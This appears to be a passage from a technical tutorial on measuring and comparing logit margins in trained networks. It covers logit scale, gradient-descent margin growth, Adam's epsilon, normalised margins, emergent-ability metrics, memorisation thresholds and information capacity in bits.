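Patching and decomposition compare margins within one network. Ranking two networks, or two checkpoints of one network, by their margins is harder because the size of a margin depends on the scale of the logits, and training can change that scale without changing any answer.

### The scale of the logits

In the earlier worked example, the correct answer had a logit of 6 and the wrong answers had logits of 4, 3.9, 3.8 and 0. Multiplying all five by the same number gives:

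| Multiplier | Strongest-competitor margin | Log-odds margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.09 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.25 | 0.999 |

The correct answer ranks first in every row, so a model that always outputs its top token would give the same answer at every scale. Doubling the unembedding matrix doubles the logits, and therefore the margins. Probabilities also change with scale, so using them instead of margins doesn't solve the problem.

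Within one model, rescaling can't change which of two facts has the larger strongest-competitor margin, since it multiplies both margins by the same number. But it can change the order of their log-odds margins, because the lead over the strongest competitor grows with the scale and the penalty for having several strong competitors does not. The other fact in that example had wrong-answer logits of 4.2, 0, 0 and 0, and its log-odds margin was higher, at 1.76. At four times the scale it is 7.20, slightly below the 7.25 in the table.

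### Training after every fact is correct

Suppose a model's logits are proportional to its weights, and it gets every fact right. Each doubling of the weights then doubles every strongest-competitor margin and lowers the cross-entropy loss. No finite weights minimise the loss, so an optimiser that follows the gradient will keep enlarging them.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens. They considered linear models trained by gradient descent on data that a linear model can classify perfectly. After $t$ steps, the weights are

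$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. They prove a similar result for cross-entropy with many classes.

The logarithm comes from the shape of the loss. Once a margin $m$ is large, the slope of the loss is about $e^{-m}$. If the margin grows at that rate, $dm/dt = e^{-m}$, which gives $m \approx \log t$. The margin would then gain about 2.3 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and another 2.3 by step 100,000.

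The same slope determines which facts influence late training. A fact with a margin of 3 has about 150 times as much effect on the gradient as one with a margin of 8, so the updates increasingly come from the facts with the smallest margins. The weights slowly turn towards the direction that gives the largest minimum margin for a given norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes late training as growth in the norm with a slow rotation. The remaining error in direction shrinks as $1/\log t$, much more slowly than the loss, which shrinks as $1/t$.

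Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier without regularisation. Its training error was zero at both epoch 2,000 and epoch 4,000, but the norm of its weights rose from 25.9 to 27.5. Validation loss rose from 1.01 to 1.18, while validation error stayed at about 8.9%. Larger logits would produce this pattern by making the model more confident in its wrong answers.

The theorem applies to a transformer's unembedding only if all the earlier layers have stopped changing. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues show that Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, can converge to a different direction.

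More direct evidence comes from small networks, including a one-layer transformer. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained these networks on arithmetic modulo 113, mostly without weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero). After training accuracy reached 100%, the weight updates became closely aligned with a direction that multiplies all the logits by a constant. In the output layers, the cosine similarity reached 0.9, and a value of 1 would mean that the updates only rescaled the logits. In the transformer, the alignment was strongest in the embedding and unembedding matrices.

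Grokking networks memorise their training pairs before they learn the rule, so the memorisation stage should resemble training on random facts. If two checkpoints both recall every fact but one has larger margins, the most likely explanation is that it trained for longer.

### Where the growth stops

Weight decay can stop the margin from growing, but the level where it stops depends on a minor setting of the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size plus a small constant, $\epsilon$. While the gradients are much larger than $\epsilon$, the steps stay about the same size even as the gradients shrink, and the margin keeps rising. The gradients shrink as $e^{-m}$, and once they fall below $\epsilon$, the steps shrink too, until weight decay cancels them. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show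 that the log-odds margin should then settle near $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

They tested this with a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 31. Columns two to four below are for a corrected implementation of the loss, and the last two are for the standard implementation in two number formats.

| $\epsilon$ | Predicted margin | Final margin | Test accuracy | Standard loss, 32-bit | Standard loss, 16-bit |
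|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 | 100% | 13.0 | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 | 99.6% | 15.1 | 5.6 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 | 99.0% | 12.7 | 5.8 |

Changing only $\epsilon$ doubled the margin, while accuracy fell very slightly. The standard loss gives smaller margins because it adds $e^{-m}$ to 1, and a computer rounds the sum to exactly 1 when $m$ exceeds about 16.6 in the 32-bit format or 5.5 in the 16-bit format (bfloat16). The loss is then zero, and the correct answer's logit receives no gradient. Two studies that report margins of 5 and 18 may therefore differ only in how they calculated the loss.

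Large margins can precede a drop in accuracy. With the standard loss, once every example is past the rounding point, the gradients almost vanish and Adam's running measure of their size decays. When a few examples drift back below that point, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by a number close to zero and takes a very large step. In a small MLP without weight decay, one such step cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. Steps like this could explain some of the drops from 100% accuracy in Basareh and colleagues' fact-memorising models.

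### Removing the scale

The best-studied remedy is to divide by the size of the weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, consider networks in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the outputs by $c^L$. For a plain ReLU network without biases, $L$ is the number of layers. They define the normalised margin as

$$\bar\gamma = \frac{\min_i m_i}{\lVert \theta \rVert^L}$$

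where $\theta$ is the vector of all the weights. In a two-layer network, doubling the weights multiplies both the minimum margin and the denominator by 4, so the ratio stays the same.

Lyu and Li prove that, under some technical conditions, a smoothed version of this ratio never falls during training once the training loss is low enough. The proof covers gradient descent and its limit of infinitely small steps. In an image classifier, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs with a constant learning rate. It reached about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. The normalised margin therefore removes growth that is only a change of scale, but it still depends on how the model is trained and for how long.

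Some of the remaining growth is a real improvement. For ReLU networks, dividing the normalised margin by a constant that limits how fast the output can change gives a distance the input can move without changing the answer. Lyu and Li also measured greater robustness to input changes in the networks they trained for longer.

The normalised margin fits transformers less well, because biases, residual connections and normalisation break the rule that the outputs scale as $c^L$. Barron and colleagues point out that enlarging the weights before a final normalisation can leave the logits unchanged. This would still raise $\lVert \theta \rVert$, so two models with identical outputs could get different scores. Weights unrelated to a fact would also lower its score.

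Dividing by the spread of the logits avoids these problems because it uses only the outputs. In the example with logits of 6, 4, 3.9, 3.8 and 0, the standard deviation is 1.95, so the strongest-competitor margin of 2 becomes a score of 1.03. Doubling the logits does not change this score. But if the weakest answer's logit falls from 0 to −6, the standard deviation rises to 4.25 and the score drops to 0.47, although the correct answer has become slightly more probable.

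Dividing every margin by the same number, such as the median standard deviation over all facts, reduces the influence of any one weak answer and keeps the facts in the same order. Any such divisor removes the link to probability, so a correct answer with a score of 1.03 could have a probability of 0.48 or 0.999.

Rescaling each model's logits to minimise its loss before comparing margins fails on a fact set that the model recalls perfectly, because a larger scaling factor always gives a lower loss.

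### Smooth margins and abrupt accuracy

If a fact's strongest-competitor margin rises from −0.5 by 0.01 per step, accuracy on that fact is zero for the first 50 steps and then jumps to 100%. Accuracy alone doesn't show the margin's steady rise before and after the jump.

Accuracy over a whole fact set changes more abruptly when the facts' margins are more alike. If the margins are normally distributed and their mean rises from −1 to 1, accuracy rises from about 2% to 98% when the standard deviation is 0.5, but only from about 37% to 63% when it is 3.

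Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small language models scored near chance while larger ones did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. For example, if an answer has five digits and a model's probability of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its score on whole answers rises from 3% to 59%.

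This argument explains how gradual improvement can look abrupt, but the margin itself could also jump. To tell whether it does, researchers have to measure it at closely spaced points in training or across a series of model sizes.

In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) fine-tuned five language models with 70 to 410 million parameters on ten sentences, each with a correct last word and a near-synonym as its competitor. One sentence was "The general who ordered the retreat would spend his life consumed by", with "shame" as the answer and "guilt" as the competitor. During training, they tracked a score that combines the model's probabilities with the similarity between the tokens' embeddings.

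In SmolLM-360M, the probability of "longing" against "yearning" hardly moved for several steps, then rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 at step 9. The measured logit gap between the two words changed by only 0.009 in that step. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the jump comes entirely from the softmax.

Their measurements don't support that conclusion. The log-odds margin did jump, because a rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.95 raises it by 2.9, however the remaining probability is split among the other tokens. Their logit gap isn't the difference between the model's actual logits, because it uses embeddings rescaled to length 1. The size of the jump is also unclear, since they give it as 0.69 but describe the score as going from −0.1 to 0.95.

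They have better evidence that the jumps don't require the embeddings to move. They repeated the training with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights, including the embeddings, unchanged. The sharp jumps disappeared in SmolLM-360M and GPT-2-medium, but several sentences still showed them in Pythia-70M. All ten also remained in Llama-3.2-1B, a model they used only for this comparison, and they couldn't explain why it differed.

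A token's gap over one competitor can be a poor guide to its probability. In Pythia-70M, the gap between "terror" and "fear" grew by 5.99, but the probability of "terror" rose only from 0.0002 to 0.078. In a separate test on the fine-tuned model, removing "fear" from the candidates left the probability of "terror" unchanged at 0.118. Nearly all the remaining probability was on tokens other than these two, perhaps including related ones such as "terrorism".

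Prakash and Dontabhaktuni suggest that logit gaps may also grow smoothly with model size on tasks where accuracy jumps, but they haven't tested this. A test during training would be simple with invented facts. After every step, one could record the correct answer's margin over its strongest competitor at that point, and check whether any fact's margin ever jumps.

### The probability of a whole sequence

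Researchers usually measure memorisation of long passages by extraction probability, the probability that the model produces the whole passage when prompted. This is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, a model that always outputs the most probable token will recite the passage perfectly, but the extraction probability is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

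An extraction probability also depends on the scale of the logits, and it can be high for text the model never saw in training. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of asking a model to repeat a passage in the prompt. Common phrases are a more realistic problem, since a good language model can predict them without memorising a particular document.

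Their solution is to set the threshold for memorisation using text that the model can't have memorised. To test Wikipedia passages, for example, a researcher

1. collects $N$ control passages from articles written after the model's training data ends, matched to the test passages in format and length,
2. scores the controls and the test passages in exactly the same way,
3. chooses an acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$ and rounds $\alpha(N+1)$ down to a whole number $K$, and
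4. counts a test passage as memorised only if its score is higher than the $K$-th highest control score.

If a test passage were just another unseen passage, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$ scores, so its chance of passing would be at most $K/(N+1)$. This bound holds only if the controls are well matched. It also applies to each passage separately, so testing thousands of passages will still produce some false positives.

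The comparison makes a large difference for short passages. OLMo 2 32B, an open language model with public training data, reproduced 7.5% of ten-token continuations from Wikipedia articles it was trained on. The false-positive rate was about 1.8%, so ordinary prediction could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

The threshold can be extremely low for long passages. Cooper and colleagues, using a related method that compares whole books, found thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for 50-token continuations in Llama 3.1 70B, which is a geometric mean probability of 29% to 38% per token. A passage just above such a threshold counts as memorised, but nobody could sample often enough to see the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if the model would also almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

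### A threshold for single facts

Cooper and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no result, but one could also report how far a score is above the threshold. For single facts, the held-out keys described earlier can replace unseen text, as long as the researcher assigns their answers the same way as for the trained keys.

With 99 held-out keys and a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest held-out margin. With 1,000 possible answers, this threshold will probably be negative. If it is −3, a trained fact with a margin of −0.5 is 2.5 above it. This is evidence that training stored something about the fact, even though the model still gives the wrong answer. Showing both the evidence of storage and the wrong answer requires reporting accuracy as well as the distance above the threshold.

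Small fact sets are harder to test this way. If there are 15 possible answers, the model will get about one held-out key in 15 right by luck. A threshold that only 5% of held-out keys exceed will then usually be positive, and some correctly recalled facts may fall below it. If we held out nine of the 45 keys in the small example, the test also couldn't achieve a false-positive rate below 10%.

If every logit doubles, all the margins and the threshold double too, so the same facts count as memorised. Each margin's distance above the threshold also doubles, but dividing it by the standard deviation of the held-out margins would correct for this. The normalised distance would still depend on the length of training if trained margins grow faster than held-out ones.

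### Bits

A larger margin does not mean that the model stores more information. Suppose a fact has $K$ equally likely answers. Identifying the correct one takes $\log_2 K$ bits without the model and $-\log_2 p$ bits with the help of its probabilities. The model therefore supplies

$$\log_2 K + \log_2 p = \log_2 K - \log_2\left(1 + e^{-L}\right)$$

bits, where $L$ is the log-odds margin. For 15 possible answers:

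| Log-odds margin | Probability | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | −3.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3.90 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 3.91 |

The total cannot exceed $\log_2 15$, or 3.91 bits. It can be negative, because a confidently wrong model is worse than no model. Raising the log-odds margin from 5 to 10 on all 45 facts adds less than half a bit altogether, while learning one more fact can add almost four bits.

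Capacity studies add up this information and divide it by the number of parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used invented biographies and estimated that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) used random data to rule out generalisation and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. The studies used different methods, so the gap between their estimates need not reflect a difference between the models.

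The results of Basareh and colleagues can be converted to the same unit. Each of their facts has as many possible answers as there are entities, and dividing the bits per fact by the weights per fact gives:

| Facts | Possible answers | Bits per fact | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 780 | 260 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| 6,240 | 2,080 | 11.0 | 2.1 |
| 49,920 | 16,640 | 14.0 | 2.2 |

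The larger models are close to Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate even though they have only one layer. None of these figures depends on the size of the margins, because Basareh and colleagues required only that the correct answer rank first.

Storing more information may reduce the margins, since the guaranteed margin in Garcia and colleagues' bound for an MLP falls as the number of facts rises. A model could therefore have large margins because it has a lot of unused capacity, or equally because its logits are large.

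### What to report

A study that uses margins should state which margin it computed and which tokens counted as candidates. It should also give:

- top-answer accuracy, the minimum margin and a few percentiles, because a mean can hide many errors, as it did in the small retrieval model;
- the typical standard deviation of the logits, so that others can correct for scale;
- the optimiser, including $\epsilon$ and weight decay, and the number format used for the loss;
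- the number of training steps, and how many came after the model first recalled every fact;
- the margins on held-out keys, how many keys there were and how the researchers chose them;
- the variation between runs with different starting weights.

Plotting the margin over training is more useful than reporting only its final value. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine-learning research methods, recommends tracking normalised margins after the training error reaches zero. Plotting the raw margin on the same graph would show how much of its growth is only a change of scale.

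A study that claims one model stores facts more securely than another should also test this directly. One way is to add random noise to each weight matrix, in proportion to the size of its weights, and count how many facts each model loses. Doubling the unembedding weights would double their noise too, so rescaling alone would not affect the result. If the model with the larger margins loses just as many facts, its larger margins are not evidence of more secure storage.
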